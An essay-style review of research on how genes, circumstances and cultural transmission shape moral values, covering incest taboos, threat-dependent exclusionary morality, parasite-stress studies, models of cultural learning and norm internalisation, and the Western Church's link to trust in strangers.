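Cofnas thinks it more likely that people forbade incest because they noticed what it did to children. William Durham searched records of 60 societies for beliefs about the consequences of incest. In 40 of them people expected punishment or misfortune, and in 20 they mentioned unhealthy offspring. The belief that incest harms offspring explains why people would object to other people's incest, since a small band has to support any disabled child born into it. The taboo is also not universal. Many traditional societies had no norm about sibling incest, commoners in Roman Egypt seem to have preferred sibling marriage for at least 250 years, and Zoroastrian priests encouraged it for much longer.

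None of this rules out Sripada's weaker proposal. People who don't want to marry their siblings can easily obey a ban on doing so, so it may last longer than a ban on something they crave. Cofnas himself thinks biology affects morality mainly through the desires of the people who make and enforce norms. But if he is right about incest, researchers cannot work out what people will value, or condemn in others, just by finding a roughly matching inherited disposition.

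### Morality that responds to threat

Buchanan and Powell's own theory requires less to be inherited than a moral grammar does. They compare exclusionary morality, which denies outsiders the concern that people show their own group, to the water flea's armour. People develop this morality when they grow up among signs of threat from outsiders, such as violence, infectious disease or competition for scarce resources. Where these signs are weak, a more inclusive morality can develop. Buchanan and Powell first call this capacity a switch but allow that a dial may be a better comparison, since people can be more or less inclusive.

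Buchanan and Powell argue that a band treating every stranger as an enemy avoids some attacks and infections but loses trading partners, allies and people to marry. Foragers traded, allied and intermarried with outsiders at least some of the time, so evolution should have favoured people who could adjust to circumstances over people who were always hostile. Buchanan and Powell admit that this flexibility may not have evolved for this purpose, but their argument requires only that people have it.

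Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality a luxury good, meaning that it is likely to become widespread and stable only where people are fairly safe and prosperous. They argue that it can erode if harsh conditions return, or if enough people believe they have returned. They cite research that links economic downturns to racism and xenophobia, and the collapse of states to stronger group loyalty and distrust of outsiders. Outbreaks of disease have had similar effects, even in rich countries far from the infection. They also cite experiments in which people from market societies treated strangers more fairly.

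The theory is harder to test than these examples suggest. Buchanan and Powell hold that good conditions permit inclusion without guaranteeing it, so a safe, rich and xenophobic country would not refute them. In their main historical example, they point out that British abolitionists succeeded in a society more prosperous and secure than ever before. But Britain had been growing richer for much of the eighteenth century while its merchants shipped enormous numbers of enslaved Africans across the Atlantic. Prosperity may have made abolition possible, but the abolitionists still had to change people's minds. They arranged speaking tours by freed slaves, circulated drawings of conditions on slave ships and gave clergymen ready-made sermons.

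Beliefs about threats cause a similar problem. A water flea detects predators in the water, but a person may fear foreigners because of a newspaper or a politician. Buchanan and Powell treat such beliefs as signs of threat. This is reasonable, since a false alarm can frighten people as much as a real one. But two groups in the same conditions can then develop opposite attitudes because they heard different stories, and much of the difference is explained by transmitted rather than evoked culture.

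Circumstances may also change more than a parameter. A woman who grows up in safety may trade with foreigners because she profits from it, which requires no change in her values. Or she may come to care about them for their own sake, which could mean that an old concern now covers more people or that she has acquired a new one. Buchanan and Powell distinguish strategic dealings from real moral concern, and suspect that early peace between groups was mostly strategic. The same inherited reaction norm could produce any of these results, so people's values might change even if the reaction norm never did.

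### Evidence from security and disease

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart gathered the best-known evidence that security affects what people want. In surveys that began in Western Europe in 1970, he asked people to choose the two most important of four national goals: keeping order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government and protecting free speech. He called people materialists if they chose order and prices, and postmaterialists if they chose the other two. Materialists far outnumbered postmaterialists among the oldest people, but the two groups were about equal among those who had grown up after the Second World War. Inglehart concluded that people who grow up secure take survival for granted and keep the priorities they form when young.

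The younger generations did not become materialists as they aged, which counts against the explanation that people become more cautious with age. In the short term, people of all ages shifted towards materialist goals when inflation rose and shifted back when it fell, as we would expect if circumstances control the setting. However, people answering Inglehart's question must rank goals, so their answers can't show whether they have stopped wanting any of them. Someone who ranks stable prices first during inflation may care about free speech as much as ever. She may also want stable prices only because she has a family to feed, in which case only her instrumental values have changed.

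Inglehart, Mansoor Moaddel and Mark Tessler later studied Iraq after the 2003 invasion and found a level of hostility to foreigners almost unseen in the other countries they had data for. This fits the idea that insecurity makes people exclusionary. But many of the foreigners Iraqis had met were occupying soldiers, and no comparable survey from before the war shows how far attitudes had changed.

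Studies of parasite stress examine whether disease in particular makes societies more closed. Corey Fincher and Randy Thornhill, whose work Buchanan and Powell build on, argued that people who keep to their own group avoid infections they have no immunity to. *How does disgust regulate social rejection?* reviews findings that regions with more infectious disease tend to be more religious and collectivist, with stricter social norms. Most of these findings are correlations between countries, and neighbouring countries are alike in many ways besides disease.

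Bromham, Hua and colleagues (2018), in *Parasites and politics*, tested correlations between parasites and culture across 50 countries. In the raw data, parasites correlated with seven of eight cultural traits. After they allowed for distance between countries and for shared ancestry, inferred from languages, the correlations with authoritarianism and sexual restrictiveness weakened or disappeared. Parasites explained nothing more about democracy once they accounted for traditionalism. Traditionalism, religiosity and collectivism still correlated with parasites, but parasites explained them no better than climate, population size or the variety of birds and mammals did. Bird diversity is unlikely to make people loyal to their families, so the correlation with parasites may not be causal either. Tropical countries have many parasites and many birds, and they differ from colder countries in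 other ways that could affect their cultures.

*Ecological Threats and Cultural Systems* (Shapouri and Rafiee, 2024) used a larger sample, of 188 countries, and found that those with more epidemics in the twentieth century were more collectivist (rank correlation 0.54). After adjustment for national wealth and world region, neither epidemics nor natural disasters predicted collectivism. Wealth did, and richer countries were less collectivist (rank correlation −0.80). Adjusting for wealth may understate the effect of disease, since disease can make a country more collectivist by keeping it poor. The study also counted only outbreaks, so it left out some persistent infections, such as the parasitic worm disease schistosomiasis.

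The result for wealth fits Inglehart's theory but does not show that security is the cause, because rich countries also have more schools and larger markets. The collectivism index also includes family size, so a country where parents have fewer children may score as less collectivist even if people there care just as much about relatives.

### Similar conditions, different values

If present conditions set the parameters, groups that live in similar conditions should come to have similar values. Buchanan and Powell describe an apparent exception in the American South, where men have traditionally been more willing than Northerners to answer an insult with violence. According to the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, many white Southerners descend from Scotch-Irish herders, while the North drew more farmers from England, Germany and the Netherlands. A thief can drive off a herd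 in a night, so where there was no effective law, a herder needed a reputation for hitting back. This code of honour persisted into the twentieth century, long after most Southerners had stopped herding and could call the police. But the South was also poorer than the North and had a much longer history of slavery, so migrants, who are discussed later, allow a better comparison.

Inglehart found something similar on a larger scale. In 2000 he and Wayne Baker reported that economic development tends to move countries' values in a common direction, but that historically Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox and Confucian countries still have different values after accounting for wealth.

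A defender of the model could reply that childhood fixes the settings, so values lag behind conditions. That explains a delay of one generation, or two if frightened parents make home feel dangerous to their children, but not a code of honour that has outlived its original conditions by several generations. A Southerner who has never owned a cow and still can't let an insult pass learned the code from people who had learned it from others, not from the threat of cattle thieves.

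## How culture passes on values and turns norms into motives

A Southern boy can learn the code of honour by seeing how other men react to insults. He may come to want revenge for its own sake, or he may only fear being called a coward if he backs down. He could behave the same way in either case, so a theory of how culture changes values has to explain how norms affect the learner's motives as well as how they pass from one person to another.

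### Copying and rebuilding

Dawkins thought of memes as something like genes, in that people copy memes from one another with occasional mistakes. The memes that people copy most become common, so a code of honour could last for centuries because it is easy to remember and shameful to break, even if following it gets some people killed.

Dual inheritance theory, which Boyd and Richerson helped found in the 1980s, also treats culture as a second system of inheritance alongside genes. But it doesn't require culture to come in gene-like units that change by blind mutation. People improve on what they learn, and they choose whom to learn from. The clockmaker John Harrison spent 37 years on a clock accurate enough for calculating a ship's longitude, combining the standard methods of his craft with tricks from other technologies. Boyd and Richerson think such work is too deliberate to resemble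 a mutation. They study how people learn, then use mathematical models to work out how those ways of learning change a population over generations.

The anthropologist Dan Sperber challenged the idea that culture spreads by copying. In *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), he argued that one version of a cultural item can cause another, nearly identical version without anyone having inherited a meme. A student whose lecturer misspells a word on the board will usually spell it correctly in her notes, because the lecturer prompted her to write the word but she already knew how to spell it. Sperber also imagined people redrawing a picture one after another, each seeing only the previous drawing. A meaningless scribble would soon change beyond recognition as each person copied the previous person's mistakes, but a five-pointed star would survive because everyone would recognise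 it and ignore the wobbly lines. Scott-Phillips later ran this thought experiment as a real one.

Sperber's school calls the pull towards familiar forms cultural attraction. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014) argue in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* that culture evolves, in the sense that some items become more common and others rarer, but that this counts as selection only under certain circumstances.

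Supporters of dual inheritance theory accept much of this. Boyd and Richerson agree that ideas "are not poured from one head into another", and Scott-Phillips says the two sides disagree about how much reconstruction matters. In 2002 Joseph Henrich and Boyd replied with a model in which no learner copies accurately, but everyone's version drifts towards one of a few stable forms. The population then behaves almost as if people were choosing among these few forms, and which one spreads depends on why people prefer one person's example to another's. Sperber's objection would be more damaging if there were only one stable form. If all children ended up distrusting strangers whatever anyone taught them, transmission would explain nothing about trust. But neighbouring societies can keep different norms for generations, so people must be passing something on.

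Reconstruction matters more for motives, which learners can't see. Sperber and Claidière (2008), in *Defining and explaining culture*, discuss the bowline, a knot that sailors can tie in the same way while picturing it differently. Similarly, two shopkeepers may both learn never to cheat a customer, one because he fears losing trade and the other because he would feel bad for the customer. Researchers who record only what shopkeepers do would say that both had learned the same norm.

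### Parents, other adults and peers

Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, who built some of the first mathematical models of culture, distinguished three routes of transmission. Vertical transmission runs from parents to children, oblique transmission from other adults to children, and horizontal transmission between people of the same generation. The route affects which norms can spread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* recounts their discussion of Italian women in the nineteenth century, whose families shrank from around five children to about two. If 10% of women wanted two children, the rest wanted five, and daughters learned only from their mothers, women who wanted two would make up only about 4% of the next generation, because they would have fewer daughters. A preference for small families can spread only if women also learn it from people other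 than their mothers.

Twin studies don't rule out that parents teach their children disgust (vertical transmission), although several attribute about half of the variation in disgust sensitivity to genes and the rest to experiences that twins don't share. Dalmaijer and Armstrong (2020), in *Cultural evolution shaped human's uniquely sensitive disgust avoidance*, point out that parents correct the toddler who reaches for something filthy and leave the squeamish one alone. A twin study can mistake the effects of this treatment for genetic effects or for unshared experience. The paper cites a simulation in which genes and the shared home each accounted for 44% of the variation, but the twin method attributed 78% to genes and 11% to the home because siblings' surroundings were less alike than the method assumed.

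Bisin and Verdier (2001), in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, worked out how a trait spreads when children learn partly from parents and partly from everyone else. Take the trait to be trusting strangers, and let *q* be the share of parents who have it. A trusting parent passes trust on directly with probability *d*₁, and a distrustful parent passes distrust on with probability *d*₂. A child whose parent fails to do so copies an adult at random, who is trusting with probability *q*. Each family has one parent and one child. The chances that a child becomes trusting are therefore:

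With a trusting parent: *d*₁ + (1 − *d*₁)*q*

With a distrustful parent: (1 − *d*₂)*q*

Weighting these by *q* and 1 − *q*, the shares of the two kinds of parent, gives the share of trusting people in the next generation:

*q*[*d*₁ + (1 − *d*₁)*q*] + (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*₂)*q* = *q* + *q*(1 − *q*)(*d*₁ − *d*₂)

The change in one generation is therefore *q*(1 − *q*)(*d*₁ − *d*₂).

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 parents are trusting, *d*₁ is 0.6 and *d*₂ is 0.3. The trusting parents pass trust on directly to 120 children. Their other 80 children copy adults at random, and 16 of these become trusting. Of the 800 children with distrustful parents, 240 learn distrust at home and 560 copy adults at random, and 112 of those 560 become trusting. That makes 248 trusting children, so the share rises from 0.20 to 0.248. If the two probabilities never changed, trusting people would be a majority by the fifth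 generation and would eventually replace everyone else.

In practice minorities often survive, and Bisin and Verdier explain this by letting parents choose how hard to try. They assume that parents judge a child's future life by their own preferences and not by the child's. A trusting mother imagines her distrustful son refusing every stranger's offer and thinks he is missing out, even if he is content. She will work harder to prevent this if most other people are distrustful, because he is unlikely to pick up trust elsewhere. In a simple version of the model, which Bisin and Verdier (2023), in *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission*, describe, each type's success is

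*d* = (1 − its share of the population) × Δ*V*

where Δ*V* is how much worse the parent thinks it is to have a child of the other type. Suppose Δ*V* is 0.6 for trusting parents and 0.3 for distrustful ones. When trusting people are a fifth of the population, they succeed directly 48% of the time and the distrustful only 6% of the time, so trust spreads. When trusting people reach two-thirds of the population, both types succeed 20% of the time and the shares stop changing.

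A trait can spread in this model even if it makes people poorer, as long as the parents who have it care enough about passing it on. Bisin and Verdier also describe a version with two extreme ideologies and a moderate one. Moderates disappear in it if extremists mind having a child at the opposite extreme at least twice as much as having a moderate child. Whether differences survive depends on how children learn. If every child averages her parent's level of trust with everyone else's, a family far from the average moves closer to it in each generation until the difference is gone.

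The equation applies to any kind of trait that is spreading. Bisin and Verdier mention attitudes to risk, time preferences and utility functions in general, but it would also work for a belief about whether strangers are honest. It can therefore show that culture could change values quickly, but not that a particular change was in values rather than beliefs.

### Majorities and prestigious people

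Copying a random adult doesn't change how common a norm is on average. Boyd and Richerson also considered conformist bias, a tendency to copy the majority more often than its size would lead one to expect. Suppose a girl observes three adults, two of whom follow a norm. If she copied one of them at random, she would adopt it two-thirds of the time. A conformist adopts it with probability 2/3 + *D*/3, where *D* measures the strength of the bias. With *D* at 0.3, that is about 77% instead of 67%. If only one of the three follows the norm, her chance of adopting it falls by the same amount. Averaging over every set of three adults she might meet gives

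*p*′ = *p* + *Dp*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)

where *p* is the norm's share now and *p*′ is its share in the next generation. At this strength, a norm that 60% of people follow rises to 61.4%, and one that 40% follow falls to 38.6%. Small steps of this kind add up, so two villages that start on opposite sides of 50% will end up with opposite norms, even if their members have the same genes and live in the same conditions.

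Conformity alone can't explain how a new norm becomes common, since every new norm starts in the minority. Prestige bias, the tendency to copy people whom others look up to, can get it started. Suppose a village has 100 adults and only the most admired woman holds a new norm. If each child copies her with probability 0.2 and otherwise copies an adult at random, the norm goes from 1% to about 21% in one generation. Conformity would still work against the norm until more than half the village held it.

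People who copy an admired hunter often can't tell which of his habits make him successful, so they may copy his prayers as well as his arrows. Their reasons for copying may also differ. Rigoli and Lennon (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, give the example of someone who copies a celebrity's haircut, who may have come to like the haircut itself or may only want people to admire him. They say nobody yet knows when copying prestigious people changes what the copier wants for its own sake.

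### From a norm to a motive

Children start treating rules as binding very early. In 2008 Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello taught two- and three-year-olds a simple game. A puppet then joined in and broke the rules. In a control condition, the puppet did the same thing in a context where it wasn't a mistake. Children of both ages protested or corrected the puppet more when it had broken a rule, and the three-year-olds did so more explicitly. The mistake hurt nobody, and the children had only just learned the rule.

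But a child who enforces a rule on a puppet may follow it herself only to please adults. In 2011 Daniel Haun and Tomasello tested 24 groups of four children aged about four and a half. Three children in each group gave the same obviously wrong answer aloud, and the fourth often went along with them. A follow-up with 18 more groups compared children's public and private answers, and found that most children had changed only their public ones. The questions were about facts rather than values, but people can also conform to moral norms without accepting them.

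In a 2020 study of eight societies, Bailey House and colleagues found that adults' generosity in a sharing experiment matched what people in their society thought was right. Children in all eight societies became more responsive to a new norm in middle childhood, which was also when their sharing began to differ from one society to another. This fits the view that children learn local norms of generosity. But a ten-year-old who shares because she has heard that sharing is right may be following her conscience or trying to avoid disapproval.

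The economist Herbert Gintis asked how evolution could have produced people who internalise norms. In his 2003 model, some people carry a gene that lets them internalise norms, so that breaking one makes them feel guilty or ashamed even if nobody finds out. Most norms that a society teaches, such as being clean or working hard, help the person who follows them. Suppose someone internalises nine norms that each raise her fitness by 1 unit, and a tenth that lowers it by 3 units because it makes her risk her life for others. She still gains 6 units, so the gene spreads. Gintis, following Herbert Simon, said that altruism can hitchhike on the useful norms. The same process could also spread a norm that helps nobody, and Gintis relied on competition between groups to explain why norms that lower individual fitness tend to benefit the group.

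Sergey Gavrilets and Peter Richerson modelled internalisation as a matter of degree in 2017. Simplified, a person in their model chooses the action with the highest

*u* = (1 − *η*)*π* + *ηv*

where *π* is the material payoff, *v* is the worth that the norm gives to the action, and *η* is how far she has internalised norms, from 0 to 1. Suppose that helping to defend the village costs her 2 units more than she gains from it, so *π* is −2, while the norm gives it a worth of 5. If staying at home scores 0, she will help once *η* exceeds 2/7, or about 0.29. Below that, the other villagers would have to pay her or threaten her.

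Raising *η* from zero makes her want something new for its own sake, so by the definitions used here her values have changed, even though *η* is only a parameter in the mathematics.

In Gavrilets and Richerson's simulations, individuals began with no internalisation of norms (*η* = 0), and the capacity to internalise them evolved under a wide range of conditions. It evolved much more easily when groups encouraged members to punish free riders than when they only encouraged members to take part. Most individuals ended up with intermediate levels of internalisation, but a few ignored norms entirely and a few others would make extreme sacrifices for the group, whatever the material loss to themselves. The simulations show that internalisation could have evolved in this way, but they can't establish that it did, or how far any real person has internalised a norm.

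In 2011, the psychologists Maciej Chudek and Joseph Henrich proposed that people have an evolved norm psychology, a set of abilities and motives for working out the local rules, remembering them, following them and punishing those who don't. Once communities punished people for breaking rules, those who learned the rules quickly would have done better. On this account, children inherit a readiness to look for rules and to mind when people break them, but they have to learn particular rules, such as the one against cheating customers. Toddlers with this readiness should pick up rules like the one in the puppet's game, although the experiment can't show whether they inherited the readiness or learned it.

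### How circumstances can teach people what to want

Gintis and the others explain why people can internalise norms, but not how a particular thing comes to matter to a particular person. Rigoli and Lennon begin with a distinction from the theory of decision-making between a person's transition function (her beliefs about which actions lead to which outcomes) and her reward function (how desirable each outcome is to her in itself). Learning that honesty brings in customers changes her transition function, while coming to care about honesty changes her reward function. This is close to the distinction between instrumental values and values held for their own sake.

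They name two ways the reward function can change. In conditioned reinforcement, something neutral acquires value because it repeatedly comes before something that people or animals already want. In one experiment, rats saw a visual cue before they received sugar water. The researchers then paired the sugar water with a chemical that made the rats sick, so that they would no longer want it. When the rats later got a lever that produced only the cue, they pressed it repeatedly. They could hardly have been using the cue to get a drink that now put them off, so they seem to have wanted the cue itself.

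Watching others can have a similar effect. In one experiment, some children performed an action and then saw a cue followed by a reward, some watched other children go through this, and a control group saw neither cue nor reward. Later, both the rewarded children and those who had only watched were more likely than the controls to do something that produced the cue, even without a reward.

Rigoli and Lennon call the other process imitative incentive learning: a person works out what others want and begins to want it too. In an experiment with children aged three to five, receiving a plastic disc for correct answers did not at first improve their performance. It did after they had watched other children receive discs for doing a task, even though they couldn't see what the task was. Rigoli and Lennon conclude that the children had come to value the discs. But a child who sees others collecting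 discs might reasonably guess that discs are useful for something, in which case only her transition function has changed. The rat experiment deals with this alternative better, because the researchers had spoiled the reward that the cue used to predict.

According to Rigoli and Lennon, these processes connect society to values. A medieval French serf whose lord punishes disobedience may come to value obedience in itself. When the structure of society changes, people are rewarded and punished in new ways and so develop new values. Imitation slows this change, because newcomers copy the old values that most people still hold. Rigoli and Lennon think this delay can be useful, since it keeps people from dropping values that have worked and helps groups keep cooperating. It could also explain why a taboo outlasts the circumstances that produced it, as the Southern code of honour did.

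Imitation may sometimes speed up changes in values rather than slow them. Rigoli and Lennon say that people prefer to copy those who have high status and seem similar to themselves. They suggest that serfs copied other serfs because nobles seemed too different, whereas poorer people today may be more willing to copy the rich. If high-status people adopt new values first, imitation should help those values spread faster.

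Rigoli and Lennon's historical examples are also speculative. After the Black Death killed about a third of Europe's population, labour was scarce and peasants could bargain with their landlords. Many revolted, and serfdom ended in many places. Rigoli and Lennon suggest that peasants had come to want freedom and autonomy. But perhaps peasants had always wanted freedom and now had a chance to get it, in which case only their strategy changed. The revolts are consistent with both explanations. For this history to support their theory, Rigoli and Lennon would need evidence that peasants wanted freedom less before the plague, or that the peasants' descendants still wanted it when it no longer benefited them.

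### The cost of learning from others

Copying other people saves a learner from discovering everything herself. Boyd and Richerson ask readers to imagine being left on an Arctic beach and having to build a kayak from driftwood and sealskins. Most would fail, even though they know what a kayak looks like. The Inuit succeeded because generations of builders had worked out which skins to use and how to join the frame. A boy who learned from them got a boat that could weigh under 15 kilograms and cross rough, freezing seas. If he had insisted on testing every feature before accepting it, he might have drowned.

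But a person who can't judge whether a practice is good also can't reliably reject a bad one. Boyd and Richerson compare this to the sense of taste. Bitterness warns people away from many poisons, but some poisons aren't bitter, and some bitter plants are harmless or work as medicines. Detecting poisons perfectly would take something like a chemist's laboratory on the tongue. Similarly, people could evolve to be more sceptical of what others teach them, but they would then learn fewer useful things. Boyd and Richerson conclude that natural selection favours people who accept most of what they observe, because this helps them on average, even though it also exposes them to harmful beliefs.

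The problem is worse for norms than for boats, because people soon notice that a kayak leaks, but someone deciding how many children to have, or whether to avenge an insult, can't try both options and compare the results. Boyd and Richerson note that people tend to be conservative about practices that are hard to test or observe, such as family organisation. A harmful norm can therefore last a long time, particularly if others punish anyone who tries an alternative. Internalisation may make this worse. When the police can deter thieves, a man has a reason to stop following the code of honour if deterrence was his only motive, but not if he values honour for its own sake.

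### How culture selects genes

Culture can also change which genes help people survive and reproduce. In most mammals, and in many people, the ability to digest lactose, the sugar in milk, declines after weaning. Some populations with a long history of dairying carry a gene variant that preserves this ability into adulthood. One estimate of the variant's advantage in Scandinavia is between 9% and 19%. A variant with a constant 10% advantage for each copy would go from 1% of the gene pool to 50% in about 48 generations, or roughly 1,200 years. The usual explanation is that keeping cattle made the variant useful. Richard Evershed and colleagues questioned the details in 2022, because Europeans had used milk for thousands of years before the variant became common. They proposed that famine and disease made drinking milk much more dangerous for people who couldn't digest lactose. Even so, the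 variant would have done little for adults who never drank milk.

Chudek and Henrich's proposal about norms has the same structure. If people punish cheats for long enough, genes that make children quick to learn what counts as cheating could spread. This is much harder to test, because nobody has found a genetic variant for guilt comparable to the one for digesting lactose. Scott-Phillips (2022) disputes the wider claim that human minds contain adaptations specifically for transmitting culture. He thinks people may have evolved to deal with one another in small groups, and that culture spreads as a by-product. In that case, people could still learn and internalise norms, but culture would have done less to shape their ability to do so.

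Disgust shows how genes and culture can contribute to one motive. People hesitate to touch fudge shaped like dog dirt, but young children largely lack this reaction, and about half of chimpanzees will eat food from a replica of faeces. Dalmaijer and Armstrong simulated 100,000 years in which people inherited avoidance of contaminated food through genes and also learned it from others. Where contamination was common and deadly, more avoidant people did better. Genetic avoidance increased, especially in populations that began with more genetic variation, but learned avoidance changed faster, even when children learned nothing from their own parents. The simulation gave genes and learning equal weight in behaviour and assumed that neither altered the other's effect, so it can't show how much each contributed to real people's disgust.

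The commenter who replied to Goetz expected memetic strategies to replace genetic ones. Boyd and Richerson think it is worth asking whether genes or culture supplied the design of a complex adaptation, and for a kayak the answer is culture. The question is less useful for a motive such as the city shopkeeper's honesty. She learned that she mustn't copy a customer's card, but she may feel guilty at the thought of it because of an inherited capacity. If Chudek and Henrich are right, that capacity spread partly because earlier communities punished people who broke their rules.

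## Trust in strangers and impartial fairness

Even if a shopkeeper would feel guilty about copying a customer's card, customers must still be willing to hand it over. This willingness to rely on strangers is called impersonal trust. Impartiality means applying the same rules to strangers as to relatives and friends, such as giving them all the correct change. A person can have either trait without the other. For example, a swindler may trust the strangers he cheats, while a clerk who treats everyone fairly may still expect other people to steal.

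### How researchers measure trust and impartiality

Many surveys ask people to choose between "most people can be trusted" and "you can't be too careful", though a sensible person could agree with both. Respondents also have to decide who "most people" are. In 2011 the social scientists Jan Delhey, Kenneth Newton and Christian Welzel found that people in some countries, particularly Confucian ones such as China, seemed to have a fairly narrow circle of people in mind.

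*The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation* (Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues, 2019) compares countries using six questions that contrast trust in family, friends and neighbours with trust in strangers, foreigners and people of other religions. The contrast makes it clearer whom people trust, but a woman who distrusts her family can score higher than one who trusts hers completely, even if both trust strangers equally.

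Some of the twin studies used trust games, which usually measure trust by how much a player sends to a stranger. The amount the stranger returns shows whether he deserved that trust.

The passenger's dilemma is one test of impartiality. Participants imagine that a friend's reckless driving has killed a pedestrian, and say whether they would support lying in court to help him. Someone who would lie seems to put friendship above a rule that applies to everyone, but she may also think the courts are corrupt and would treat her friend unjustly.

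The anthropologist Agustín Fuentes, in a commentary in *Cognitive bugs, alternative models, and new data* (2022), sees much room for debate about how to compare trust, fairness and values across cultures, because the usual definitions come from one Western intellectual tradition. Records of what people do, such as whether diplomats pay their parking fines, avoid some of this problem.

### Fairness games in fifteen populations

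Live Science reported on *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010), by Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues. They ran three games with 2,148 people in 15 populations, including Hadza foragers in Tanzania, herders in Kenya, fishing villagers in Colombia and employees in Accra, Ghana. Players were anonymous to each other, and the stake was a day's local wage.

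In the dictator game, one player divides a stake with another, who has no say. In the ultimatum game, the second player decides in advance which offers to reject, and if the actual offer is one of them, both players get nothing. The third-party punishment game adds an onlooker to the dictator game, who receives half as much as the stake and can spend a fifth of that money to punish the first player. Suppose the stake is $100 and the first player gives away only $10. If the onlooker pays $10 of her $50 to punish him, the first player loses $30. He ends up with $60, the second player with $10 and the onlooker with $40. Someone who cared only about money would give nothing in the dictator game and never pay to punish.

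Average offers in the dictator game ranged from 26% to 47% of the stake. Henrich and colleagues compared these offers with market integration, measured as the share of its calories that a household bought rather than grew, hunted or fished. This share ranged from zero among the Hadza to 100% among the Accra employees. A community that bought 20 percentage points more of its food offered 3.4 points more in the dictator game and about 2 points more in each of the other games, after allowing for age, sex, education, income, wealth, household size and community size. Market integration accounted for 52% of the variation in the 15 populations' average dictator offers. One exception was the Au of New Guinea, who bought about 1% of their food but made fairly high offers, as they had in an earlier round of experiments.

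Muslims and Christians offered about 6 points more than other participants in the dictator game and 10 points more in the ultimatum game, but hardly any more in the third-party game. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for markets. Only about one participant in nine followed no world religion, and most of them lived in a few places. When Henrich and colleagues allowed for differences between continents, the link with religion disappeared but the link with markets remained.

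People in larger communities were more willing to punish low offers. In communities of about 50 people, the most common choice was to accept any offer. In communities of about 5,000, it was to punish every offer below half. Henrich and colleagues think that gossip and reputation can keep people honest in a small community, but that larger ones need members who will punish cheats at their own expense.

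These results count against the rival account that people treat strangers well out of habits that evolved for kin. If that were the whole explanation, fairness should not vary so much between populations or correlate so closely with involvement in markets. However, the study compares communities at one time, so it can't show that taking part in markets made people fairer. Traders may prefer to do business with communities that were already fair, and people who dislike dealing with outsiders may stay away from markets.

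Low offers also do not show that foragers are selfish. People in small communities normally decide how to treat someone by what they know about him, such as whether he is a cousin or once helped them. Players in these games don't have that information, so they have to rely on whatever norm they have for outsiders. A forager who gives an anonymous player a quarter of the money may share far more with the people in her camp.

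### From cousin marriage to impartial rules

Schulz and colleagues, who include Henrich, look for an older cause in the family. Harvard Magazine's *Can the Catholic Church Help Explain Western Psychology?* reports that Henrich and others argued in 2010 that psychologists mostly study people from WEIRD societies (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), who differ from most of humanity. Schulz and colleagues try to explain part of that difference.

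Their account begins with kin-based institutions, the norms that tell people whom to marry, where to live and which relatives to help. Mobile foragers often kept ties with many distant relatives, whom they could turn to when food ran out. After farming began about 12,000 years ago, communities had land to defend, and norms that bound families more tightly became common. When cousins marry, for example, two branches of a family renew their tie, but each loses a chance to form one with another family. If this is right, trust in outsiders may have fallen when people took up farming and risen again much later, so foragers and city dwellers would not be exact opposites.

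According to Schulz and colleagues, most Europeans once lived much like farmers elsewhere, with clans, cousin marriage and men who had several wives. The Western Church, the branch of Christianity that became Roman Catholicism, gradually undermined these practices. Passmore and Watts write in *WEIRD People and The Western Church* that a church council at Elvira forbade a widower to marry his wife's sister in 305, and that Pope Gregory I prohibited marriage between first cousins in 600. Early in the second millennium the ban reached sixth cousins. The Church also opposed arranged marriages, concubines and legal adoption, so many families died out because they had no legitimate heir. By 1500 much of Europe lived in small households built around one married couple.

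A young man without a clan had to look for work, partners and help among people unrelated to him. He did better if strangers thought him honest, and he had more to gain from rules that treated everyone alike. In a clan, elders would have praised him for obedience and putting his relatives first. Schulz and colleagues think that people's motives and perceptions, as well as their behaviour, adapt to the social world they grow up in. Over generations, Europeans would have become more individualistic and fairer towards strangers.

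### What the comparisons found

Schulz and colleagues tested this with 24 measures of psychology and behaviour. For each country, they calculated how many centuries the population's ancestors had lived under the medieval Western Church, accounting for migration after 1500. They also built an index of kinship intensity from five customs: cousin marriage, polygyny (men having several wives), extended families living together, lineages, and communities organised around clans or marriage within the village.

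Countries with longer exposure to the Western Church trusted outsiders more relative to insiders, with a rank correlation of 0.57. The correlation was only 0.06 for the Eastern Church, whose bans on cousin marriage were never as broad. People from countries with longer Western exposure were also less willing to lie for the friend in the passenger's dilemma (−0.69). Their UN diplomats in New York accumulated fewer unpaid parking tickets (−0.47), although immunity meant the city couldn't make them pay.

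Schulz and colleagues estimated that each century under the Western Church was associated with a rise of 0.18 standard deviations in relative trust in outsiders, after controlling for four features of geography. But countries that were under the Church for longer also tend to be richer and have better courts. *Mapping the end of incest and dawn of individualism* (2019), a summary from Harvard University, notes that trust in strangers correlates with national wealth and faster growth, but that nobody yet knows which causes which.

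Comparing regions within the same country removes many of these differences. Across 440 regions in 36 European countries, an extra thousand years under the Church went with 0.12 standard deviations more trust. If two regions differed by that much time, and half the people in the one with less scored above the European average, about 55% would in the other. Schulz and colleagues consider this large, given that Christianity had reached all of Europe by 1500. The effect is still small compared with the differences between people in any one region.

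The national and regional figures are not directly comparable. The national one uses the spread of country averages as its unit, while the regional one uses the much wider spread of individual answers. The survey questions also differ.

Italy offers evidence from behaviour. In the provinces with the most cousin marriage, fewer than 30% of households used cheques, and households kept about 40% of their financial wealth in cash. In provinces with almost no cousin marriage, more than 60% used cheques, and households kept less than 15% in cash. Provinces with twice as much cousin marriage as others also collected about 8 fewer bags of donated blood per 1,000 people, where the average was 28.

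Paying by cheque or card requires some trust in strangers. But a family that borrows from relatives and keeps its savings in cash may do so because local banks are unreliable rather than because it distrusts strangers, and controlling for education, income and wealth does not fully rule this out. Blood donation is harder to explain this way because donors are unpaid and give to people they will never meet.

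### Neighbours and shared ancestry

Economists have published many studies that trace present attitudes to events centuries ago. Critics object that, as in the research on parasites, neighbouring places are too alike to provide independent tests. Suppose a researcher has data on 40 countries that really form eight groups of five near-identical neighbours. Her sample is closer to eight observations than 40, and the true standard error is about 2.2 times the one she calculates. A result that seems to be 3.5 standard errors from zero, which would almost never happen by chance, is really only about 1.6 standard errors away.

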